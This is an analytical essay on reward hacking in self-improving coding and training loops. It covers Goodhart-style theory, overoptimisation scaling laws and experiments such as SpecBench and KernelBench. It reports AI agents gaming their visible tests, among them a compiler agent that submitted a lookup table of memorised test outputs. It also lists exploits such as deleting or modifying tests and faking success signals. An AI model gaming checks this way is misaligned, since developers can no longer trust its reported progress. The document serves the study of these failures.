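# How reward proxy gaming changes as self-improving agents optimise for longer

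## Proxy scores, true goals and what counts as a longer run

A self-improving AI agent repeatedly changes a program, a model or its own code, and keeps the changes that raise a measurable score. The score is only a proxy for what the designers want, so it can rise without a matching gain in what they want. Any such rise is *proxy gaming*, a plainer name for what most papers call reward hacking.

The simplest loop of this kind works on a single program. A developer gives an agent (a language model with tools for editing files and running commands) a written specification and a set of tests. The agent writes the program, runs the tests, edits the code to fix the failures and runs the tests again. The software around the agent keeps the version with the highest pass rate and starts the next round from there. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) set 30 such tasks in *SpecBench*, from a small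 parser to an operating-system kernel, and wrote a second suite of tests for each task that the agent never sees. They worried that long runs produce more code than any developer can review, leaving test results as almost the only evidence of progress.

In this loop the pass rate on the visible tests is the *proxy score*. The *true objective* is a program that meets the whole specification. Nobody can measure that directly, so the hidden suite serves as a *held-out evaluation*, a check on whether a gain in the proxy score is real. The *proxy gap* is the difference between the two:

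proxy gap = proxy score − held-out score

Both scores have to be on the same scale, which is easy with pass rates but requires normalising for scores such as a program's speed. The *gaming rate* is the share of tasks, runs or outputs that researchers label as proxy gaming. An average gap of 10 points could mean that every run's proxy score is 10 points too high, or that one run in ten is worthless and the others are fine, and only the gaming rate would distinguish the two. The sign of the gap varies between papers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the proxy from the true reward, so gaming makes its figure negative.

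The underlying idea comes from economics. Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal definition. Let P be the proxy reward that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns on average, and T the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, a and b, such that

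P(a) < P(b) and T(a) > T(b)

so that moving from a to b looks like progress and is a loss. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0, while the owner prefers the other two rooms by 2 to 1. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

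Safe proxies of this kind are scarce. When the agent may choose among all policies, including randomised ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. Because the definition assumes nothing about the path optimisation takes, it determines whether gaming is possible, but not whether or when it will happen in a particular run. The definition is also stricter than everyday usage in coding research, where a proxy score that rises while the true score stays flat counts as gaming.

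### Overfitting, partial solutions and exploits

A program *overfits* its visible tests when it handles the cases they contain but fails on similar ones. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A user had reported that Django's admin pages displayed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON, a standard text format. A language model wrote a repair and a test. The repair failed the test, and a revised repair passed it by converting values to JSON. Django's own hidden test also included a value that JSON cannot represent, and required it to be displayed unchanged. The revised code displayed an empty placeholder instead, a mistake that a hurried human programmer could easily have made.

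Software engineers called such repairs "overfitting patches" well before language models wrote any, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025). The paper also cites an estimate that these patches inflate reported success rates on SWE-bench, a widely used set of real bug reports, by 6.2 percentage points on average.

A *partial solution* has parts that work separately but fail together. In the SQL database task of Zhao and colleagues, the visible tests check the main query operations one at a time. Agents often wrote a separate handler for each operation, with no shared record of which columns exist. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because a query that joins two tables and then groups the result needs the handlers to pass information to each other.

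A *deliberate exploit* bypasses the task. One agent, asked to write a compiler for the C programming language, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists other well-known exploits: deleting or modifying the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and ending the program early with a signal that reports success.

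### Why a gap does not show intent

All three behaviours produce a positive gap, and we cannot tell from the size of the gap which one occurred. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming, arguing that their held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification. That seems too strong given their own results. When they read the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures of combination far more common, and they say that in the case of the SQL database the agent was not deliberately hacking anything. Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones despite near-identical visible scores, a pattern that lack of skill would produce too.

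Their most informative case is a compiler that nobody had optimised against the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote it under continuous human supervision, using a different public collection of over 900 test programs. The compiler scored 97.8% on the visible suite and 83.3% on the held-out suite. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that it accepted when it should have rejected them, because the public collection had tested it only on valid ones. The gap exposed a blind spot in the development tests and is not evidence of an attempt to cheat.

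To count exploits, researchers therefore have to read the code or the record of the agent's actions, and the total depends on what they count as one. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faults in computer systems, uses a language model to give each attempt a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The threshold is 0.3 for an attempt at gaming, which includes probing for solution files, and 0.85 for an exploit. An exploit that also earns the reward counts as successful. The same records therefore yield three gaming rates, and a comparison between two studies, or between short and long runs, means little unless both sides use the same rule.

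Even "deliberate" is best read as describing the solution, not the agent's state of mind. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that an agent that games a score is often doing exactly what the score rewards. The fault may lie in the reward or in an environment that lets the agent bypass the task, and the boundary between the two is fuzzy.

### What the loop changes

The loops described so far improve an *artefact*, such as a compiler, a database or a piece of code that should run faster, while the model that writes it stays the same. Some researchers would not call this self-improvement. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), reserves the label for systems that retain changes to the agent and perform better later because of them. This excludes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms. The broader usage is still convenient here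 because artefact loops select on a proxy score in the same way and are much easier to study.

Other loops change the *model's weights*, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Still other loops leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the *agent's own code*, the software that controls what the model reads, which tools it has and which candidate it works on next.

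This difference affects what happens to an exploit after the loop finds it. A developer can throw away a bad program, but a habit trained into the weights can surface in tasks unrelated to the original exploit, and a flaw in the agent's own code passes to every later version that keeps that code. Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that deeper changes influence more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse.

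Loops can also be nested, and whether an evaluation counts as held-out then depends on which loop is selecting on it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which an inner agent improves programs using visible scores, while an outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent's programs do better on hidden data. The hidden score is therefore a held-out evaluation for the inner loop but the proxy score for the outer loop, because it determines which rewrites are kept. To check that the gains were real, the team needed further benchmarks that had played no part in selection. On one such set of tasks, the gaming rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the last one.

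### What "longer" can mean

*Optimisation length* is how long a loop keeps selecting for a higher proxy score, and its unit depends on the kind of loop. A *search step* is one round in which an agent proposes a candidate and has it scored, with the weights unchanged. A *training step* is one update of the weights. A *generation* is one accepted rewrite of the agent, and the next rewrite starts from that new version.

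These units do not convert into each other. The main AIDE² run lasted eight days and accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. Counting only those seven generations understates how much searching the run did, because grading each working candidate meant running complete inner searches on a whole set of tasks. A hundred search steps on one program also have little in common with a hundred updates to a model's weights.

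The word "horizon" is more confusing, because papers use it for several quantities other than optimisation length. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of actions it requires, and separates this from how much text a model can take in at once and from whether a system remembers anything between sessions. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in the time a person would need, that an agent completes at a fixed rate of success. *You don't need long context* (2026) calls a context long if it comes close to filling a significant fraction of a frontier model's context window, the most text the model can process at once. For many such models, that window is about 256,000 tokens (word fragments) or more. Context length doesn't determine optimisation length, since an agent can read a long input and act once, or run a thousand rounds of selection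 with a short prompt each time.

*SpecBench* uses "long-horizon" to refer to task size, measured in lines of code in a reference solution. The 90th-percentile gap grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Because this result compares tasks of different sizes, a developer can't use it to predict what another fifty rounds on the same task would do.

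Counting an agent's actions is also an imperfect way to measure run length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and notes that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. If long runs show more gaming than short ones, task difficulty may explain both the length and the gaming, because hard tasks make agents take more steps and make honest success less likely. Measuring the proxy and true scores on the same tasks at successive steps gives a cleaner comparison.

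### Four ways for gaming to get worse

Suppose an experiment does this and reports that gaming worsens with optimisation length. That could still mean any of four things.

The gap may widen even as the program improves. If the visible pass rate climbs from 50% to 95% while the held-out rate climbs from 45% to 60%, the gap grows from 5 points to 35. The developer has a better program than before but greatly overestimates how good it is.

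Gaming may affect more runs as they get longer. Some increase is expected even if no step is riskier than any other, because each step is another chance for gaming to appear. The *per-step hazard* is the chance that gaming first appears at a given step in a run that has been free of it so far. With a constant hazard of 1%, about 10% of runs would contain gaming after 10 steps and 63% after 100. Studies of training often instead report the *onset*, which is the first training step at which the gaming rate passes a stated threshold.

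The true score may fall, as in a curve that Skalse and colleagues use for illustration, where the true reward rises with the proxy for a while and then drops as the proxy keeps climbing. It fell in the C compiler task. Earlier in the run that produced the lookup table, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher, and the held-out score dropped to zero. Stopping early would have saved a working program in this run, but it would have lost real gains in the earlier example.

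Finally, one exploit may cause another. In the strict sense, *compounding* means that earlier gaming makes later gaming more likely or more severe, beyond the effect of having more chances. An agent might build its next edits on top of a lookup table, or training might reinforce a habit of looking for shortcuts. Papers use the word more loosely. Zhao and colleagues write that hacking "compounds", citing code-optimisation experiments in which the gap between apparent and real success grew from 26.4% of tasks at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100, but a constant chance of gaming at each step could produce a similar rise. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare runs that contain an early exploit with otherwise similar runs that do not, over the same number of further steps.

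## What theory predicts as selection continues

Selecting programs by a noisy score can widen the proxy gap even without any exploit. Suppose an agent writes several programs independently, and each program's proxy score is its true value plus a random error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The loop keeps the program with the highest proxy score.

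The winner's proxy score averages 2.18 with 10 candidates and 3.55 with 100. Half of each average is true value and half is error, because the two vary by the same amount and so contribute equally to a high score. Going from 10 to 100 candidates therefore raises both the expected true value and the expected overestimate from about 1.09 to 1.77. A developer who looked only at the overestimate would think the search was going wrong, even though it was finding better programs.

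With a less accurate proxy, more of the winning score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normal distributions. If value has variance v, error has variance e and both average zero, a candidate with proxy score s has an expected true value of

s × v / (v + e)

Doubling the error's standard deviation quadruples e, so on average only a fifth of the score reflects true value. The best of 100 candidates then has an expected true value of 1.12 and an overestimate of 4.49. In this model, further selection keeps raising the expected true value however long it continues, but by less and less. In the original example, going from 10 to 100 candidates adds about 0.7, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.5.

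### Rare but enormous errors

That conclusion depends on very large errors being very rare. Suppose one candidate in a hundred triggers a fault in the scoring program that adds 1,000 points to its score. Among 10 candidates the fault seldom appears, and the winner's expected true value is 0.99. Among 100 candidates it appears in 63% of searches, and whenever it does, a candidate with the fault wins regardless of its true value. The winner's expected true value drops to 0.77, so in this example, selecting from more candidates gives a worse result.

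The harm is temporary in this case, because a fixed bonus stops affecting the choice once all the top-scoring candidates have it. Among 10,000 candidates, about 100 have the fault, the loop picks the best of those, and the expected true value is back at 1.77. With the fault, the loop needs a hundred times as many candidates to reach that value.

Errors with no fixed size are worse, because a larger one can always turn up. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In symbols, for every t > 0,

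e^(tx) × Pr(error > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one extreme value is usually responsible. Suppose the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail. Kwa and colleagues prove, under slightly stronger technical conditions, that as the loop's threshold for proxy scores rises, the expected true value of the candidates it accepts returns to the average before selection. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, as a normal distribution's is, the expected true value instead grows without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound.

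Both theorems describe the limit of extreme selection, so they guarantee nothing about a run of moderate length. In the scoring fault above, the error is light-tailed, since it never gets much beyond 1,000, but the true value still fell as the number of candidates rose from 10 to 100.

The risk of heavy-tailed errors depends on the score. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so no single error can be arbitrarily large, whereas a broken timer could show almost any speed-up. Developers can cap the score, but Kwa and colleagues point out that capping can distort the goal. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards might receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

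They also examined two reward models, which are trained to predict how much people would like a piece of text. The scores looked light-tailed overall, and a deliberate search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it couldn't rule out extreme errors elsewhere.

### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence is the weaker assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which selection fails even though the errors are light-tailed and the proxy is correct on average at every level of true value. Let the true value be standard normal. Candidates with a value between −1 and 1 receive a random error with standard deviation 2, and the proxy scores all other candidates perfectly. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre candidates, because only they can be overrated. As the selection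 threshold rises, the expected true value falls back to zero.

Pushing a proxy to an extreme can also work against the goal. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and continued selection will push answers well past the useful length. Similarly, the lookup-table compiler in *SpecBench* had the highest visible score but no real value.

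### Measuring the strength of selection

The number of candidates measures optimisation well enough when a loop draws them all from one source. To compare different methods, researchers usually use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs. If Q(x) is the probability of output x before selection and P(x) is its probability afterwards, then

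KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero if selection changes nothing and grows as P concentrates on outputs that were rare under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

For *best-of-n* selection, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the divergence follows from a short calculation. Describe each candidate by its rank u, the fraction of all possible candidates that it beats. Before selection u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The best of n candidates has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the winner's density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Putting the two densities into the definition gives

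KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

Under the winner's density the average of log u is −1/n, and so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 3.62 nats for n = 100.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, however many candidates the loop draws. The formula is close to exact when candidates rarely repeat. Coarse scores such as pass or fail produce many ties, so the formula can greatly overstate how much selection has happened when they are used.

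KL also limits how much a score can rise. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if the unselected scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², then

expected gain in proxy score ≤ √(2σ² × KL)

In the opening example σ² is 2, so the limits are 2.37 for 10 candidates and 3.80 for 100, not far above the actual gains of 2.18 and 3.55. No selection method can exceed the limit. Kwa and colleagues show that this limit disappears when the tails are heavy. They raise the combined probability of all outputs that score above a very high threshold t to c/t. The average score rises by about c, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The resulting model behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score. Developers often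 add a penalty on KL during training to keep a model close to its starting point, but this change would barely increase the penalty.

### Building on earlier winners

Best-of-n draws every candidate from the same source, whereas most self-improving loops start each round from the last winner. Suppose an agent runs such a loop for ten rounds, trying ten edits to the current program in each round and keeping the one with the highest score. If each edit changes the true value and the score's error by independent standard normal amounts, each round adds 1.09 to both on average, and ten rounds add 10.9. Choosing the highest-scoring of a hundred independent edits to the original program would add only 1.77 to each.

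The sequential loop tries the same number of candidates, but both the real improvement and the overestimate are about six times as large. Its divergence can reach 14.0 nats instead of 3.62. The example generously assumes that improvements never get harder to find. It also assumes that errors persist from round to round, as a blind spot in the tests would. Random timer noise would not accumulate this way if the loop remeasured every version.

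Gao and colleagues found a comparable difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, in which each update starts from the model produced by the last. KL divergence grows roughly as log n in best-of-n, but it grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps in their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL to reach the same true score, and its true score began to fall at a much higher KL. They conclude that KL is useful for tracking one method over time but unsuitable for comparing how much different methods optimise. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing the proxy score or the true score.

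### The rise and fall of the true score

The same 2022 paper contains the best-known curves for how the true score changes with optimisation. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. The team then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score as the true score.

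They fitted the results with d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true score, and the coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how efficiently early optimisation produces real gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. They don't trust the reinforcement-learning formula very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

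The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This is at d = α/(2β), where the true gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, apparently by mistake, since that is the value of d at the peak.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score would peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. It would return to its starting level at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion. A developer using best-of-n would therefore probably see the score start to fall, but would be very unlikely to see it fall all the way back. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

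Independent normal error can't produce such a decline, as the opening example showed. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to selection pushing answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they likewise suspect that errors in the earlier experiments depended on the true value.

Larger proxies and more comparison data led to higher true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely improved on chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given KL, although the team warned that this might depend on their training settings.

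The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and results for individual questions are much less regular. One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's.

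Replacing the proxy during a run changes the prediction. Suppose developers train a new reward model at k evenly spaced points along the distance d, and that α and β stay the same each time. Gao and colleagues derive a final true gain of

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

If the replacements come at a fixed interval, d/k is constant and the true score rises in a straight line instead of bending downwards. The paper predicts that the formula will fail if the intervals become too short, but does not test this. Its results also come from single answers to written prompts, produced by models too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and it warns that stronger models might break the pattern.

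### How much evidence the proxy contains

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers train the proxy on M pairwise comparisons and allow a divergence of at most K nats, the best achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once K exceeds roughly log M, a longer search has no more evidence to use.

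In this theoretical model, each possible response has a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is relevant. The developers choose which pairs of responses to compare without knowing anything about the values, and the optimised model then picks a relevant response.

The proof gives two separate upper bounds on the gain. The first comes from the divergence budget. For any t > 0, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2, and minimising over t gives σ√(2K), the same square-root limit as Mroueh's but applied to the true score. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so picking one of those yields only an average result. Even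 perfect knowledge of the compared responses would yield no more than the best of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues show that a model can come close to these ceilings. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses to produce a complete ranking. The model then draws a random group of about e^K relevant responses from the ranking and picks the best one, which uses at most K nats. The gain is within a constant factor of the ceiling, and the same scaling holds when the comparisons contain random mistakes.

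Because of the logarithm, more data raises the ceiling slowly. With σ = 1 and p = 1, the data ceiling is 3.90 for a thousand comparisons and 5.39 for a million, so a thousandfold increase in data raises it by only 38%. The theorem limits the best possible result, but it doesn't imply that the true score must fall once K exceeds log M. The score could level off with a well-designed optimiser, though a careless one could do worse.

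The experiments support the slow growth more strongly than the exact formula. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true gain, but log M without the square root explained 99.0%. A straight line in M explained only 57%. The square-root version fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with noise-free comparisons. With noisy comparisons, the fits explained only around 95% to 96% of the variation, below the 97% to 99% reported in the abstract.

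In a coding loop, the closest counterpart to M is the number of distinct tests behind the visible score, though this is only an analogy. A fixed test suite contains a fixed amount of evidence, and so does a held-out set that developers use repeatedly to choose between versions. The theorem also assumes that nobody chooses comparisons in response to earlier results, so it doesn't cover a loop that writes new tests after examining its own winners. The paper leaves that case to future work.

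### Why the true score turns

The curves of Gao and colleagues describe a peak but don't explain it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. To illustrate, suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between making a program faster (x hours) and making it handle unusual inputs (y hours). The proxy score is 2x + y, while the developer's true value is x + 2y.

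At first the agent has spare time, and the quickest way to raise the proxy is to spend two hours on speed for every hour on unusual inputs. Both scores rise until the ten hours run out, when the proxy stands at 16.7 and the true value at 13.3. From then on, the agent can raise the proxy only by moving time from unusual inputs to speed. If it moves all of it, the proxy reaches 20 and the true value falls to 10. The proxy is the same throughout, and the true value starts to fall because the agent can no longer improve both scores together once its time is used up.

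Karwowski and colleagues prove the general version for environments with finitely many states and actions. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. While the policy is inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true score if the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it must turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true score. Further optimisation brings more turns, each with the same risk, and the risk is greater when the angle between the proxy and true reward is larger.

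The proxy's gain per unit of movement never increases along the steepest path, so developers can use it to decide when to stop. If they know that the angle is at most θ, they should stop when the gain per unit falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the ten-hour example, the angle is about 37 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit before the hours run out and 0.71 afterwards, so under this rule the agent stops exactly at the peak.

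The true score rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 simulated cases, which covered small grid worlds and randomly generated environments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might start to fall. If developers underestimate the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

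*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more pessimistic result, that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. The danger in this model comes from the agent's capability, which a longer run may or may not increase.

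### From nats to agent steps

None of these models predicts how much gaming another ten steps of an agent's run will add. One obstacle is that steps are hard to convert into divergence. A hundred search steps amount to at most 3.62 nats if each is a fresh attempt and the loop keeps the best, but could amount to 140 nats if each step picks the best of ten edits to the previous winner. Measuring the actual divergence would require estimating how likely the agent was to write the final program without selection, which is very hard for thousands of lines of code. The conversion is easier in reinforcement learning because d grows roughly in proportion to training steps, but the rate depends on settings that control how far each update can move the model.

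The models also assume that some things stay fixed when an agent in fact changes them as it works. Best-of-n draws every candidate from the same distribution, whereas a coding agent reads the test failures and writes its next edit to make those tests pass. That may make honest repairs more likely, but it may also lead the agent to write a special case for one test input. Karwowski and colleagues assume a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions. Aouad and colleagues assume that each response's value is independent of the others, but successive versions of one program share most of their code.

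The theories predict average scores, which are not enough to calculate a gaming rate or a per-step hazard. To estimate the hazard, researchers have to follow actual runs and record when gaming first appears in each.

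## Experiments on code-improving loops from 10 to 100 steps

Most experiments on code-improving loops report scores only for the finished program. Researchers at Weco AI instead measured visible and held-out scores at successive search steps. Their short workshop paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, covers 100-step runs on small, speed-critical programs. Their May 2026 paper, *SpecBench*, covers much larger programs and includes the earlier study as an appendix.

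*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) had already described how a loop can cause gaming without any training. In its Twitter example, an agent that tries to increase engagement rereads its earlier posts and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The model's weights never change, so the drift comes entirely from the results that the loop feeds back into the prompt.

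Weco has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells software that repeatedly edits a customer's code and keeps whatever improves a chosen metric. The software uses AIDE, one of the search methods that *SpecBench* tests. Two of the four people who wrote both papers, Zhengyao Jiang and Yuxiang Wu, founded the company, which raised $8 million in 2025 according to the profile accompanying Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. High gaming rates are not good publicity for such a product, so Weco has no obvious motive to exaggerate them. But it also develops ways to reduce gaming, and independent measurements would be more convincing.

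### Kernels and contest problems

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, such as normalising a set of numbers. The 100-step study used 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench, a public collection, and the agent received a working kernel for each. The proxy score was the speed-up when the new kernel ran by itself. The held-out score measured whether training a complete model ran faster with the new kernel.

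Another ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contest problems that call for good approximate solutions, in areas such as packing and scheduling. The agent saw its score on a limited number of test cases, while the held-out score covered the full hidden set.

At each step the agent proposed an edit and ran the visible evaluation, and a tree search chose which version to work on next. Three models from late 2025 each ran three times per task, for 100 steps each time. Besides this baseline, there were four configurations in which the agent sometimes reviewed its own history for signs of gaming.

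A kernel run counts as gaming if the visible speed-up is above 1.0× but the speed-up in training is 1.0× or less, or if the training test fails. A contest run counts if the visible score improves but the hidden score doesn't. The study also reports an average gap, which is the visible improvement minus the held-out improvement, both relative to the starting program. A kernel that runs 1.8 times as fast by itself but leaves training speed unchanged has a gap of 0.8.

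The baseline results were as follows, with the reported uncertainty after each ± sign:

| Model | Kernel gaming rate | Kernel gap | Contest gaming rate | Contest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 43.3% ± 19.3 | 2.24 ± 2.10 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 0.96 ± 0.24 | 55.7% ± 5.8 | 1.84 ± 1.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 33.3% ± 13.1 | 0.83 ± 0.08 |

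The three models average 78.5% on kernels and 44.1% on contest problems. The abstract gives 73.8% and 46.8%, apparently because those averages pool the baseline with the self-review configurations.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest gaming rate on kernels and the lowest on contest problems, and the reverse was true of GPT-5.1-Codex. The rates therefore depend heavily on the task and its tests, and they don't support a general ranking of models by their tendency to cheat. The contest figures are also very uncertain, because each round has only ten problems and a single one can change the round's rate by 10 percentage points. The team describes gaming on the contest problems as overfitting to the visible test cases, which is a much milder failure than bypassing the task.

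### What rose from 26.4% to 57.8%

The study's main evidence about run length comes from the kernels, where the reported figure rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. In the abstract, this figure is the percentage of reward hacking. The graph's caption seems consistent with that, since it describes the fraction of tasks with a visible speed-up but none in training. In the results section, however, the figure is the gap between the proxy and real success rates.

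These are different quantities. Let V be the share of runs in which only the visible score improves, and H the share in which only the held-out score improves. Then

gaming rate = V

difference between success rates = V − H

Runs that improve both scores raise both success rates equally, so they cancel out of the difference. The two quantities are equal only if every run that speeds up training also speeds up the isolated kernel.

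Neither reading fits the other results. If 57.8% is the gaming rate at step 100, it should be close to the baseline rate of 78.5% or the overall rate of 73.8%, because those runs also lasted 100 steps. If it is the difference between success rates, a baseline V of 78.5% requires H to be 20.7%. V and H would then account for 99.2% of runs, and it is hard to believe that both scores improved or neither did in fewer than one run in a hundred. Using the overall rate instead makes H 16.0%, so roughly one run in six would still have sped up training with a kernel that was no faster by itself.

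The team doesn't explain the discrepancy. The graph may omit kernels that failed the training test. The labelling rule counts these as gaming, but the caption doesn't mention them. The rates may also have different denominators. If 78.3% of runs had a visible speed-up and 73.8% of those speed-ups disappeared in training, the gaming rate among all runs would be 57.8%. But the written definition divides by all tasks, which counts against this second explanation.

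The figure more than doubled on either reading, but later improvements are not necessarily less trustworthy. A run can count as gaming only once it has a visible speed-up, and longer runs have more chances to find one. If 35% of tasks had a visible speed-up at step 10 and 77% at step 100, and three quarters of the speed-ups disappeared in training at both points, the gaming rate would rise from 26% to 58%, almost exactly as reported. The share of tasks with a real speed-up would also rise, from 9% to 19%.

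In that example, a developer would be wrong to stop at step 10, because the extra steps double the number of useful kernels. If the share of false speed-ups had instead grown from half to three quarters, stopping early would be more attractive. To distinguish these cases, the team would need to report what fraction of the visible speed-ups carried over to training at each step. The paper calls the rise consistent with compounding, but the curve alone is not enough to establish compounding.

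### How a useful kernel can count as gaming

A kernel can be much faster and still make almost no difference to training, because training spends most of its time on other operations. If a kernel takes up a fraction f of training time and becomes s times as fast, the whole training run speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of training time, so that even an infinitely fast version would speed up training by only about 2%. If an agent honestly doubles the kernel's speed, training runs about 1.0% faster. If measurements of training speed have a random error with a standard deviation of 2%, the measured speed-up will be 1.0× or less about 31% of the time. In those cases the study's rule would label the kernel as gaming, even though it is correct and runs twice as fast.

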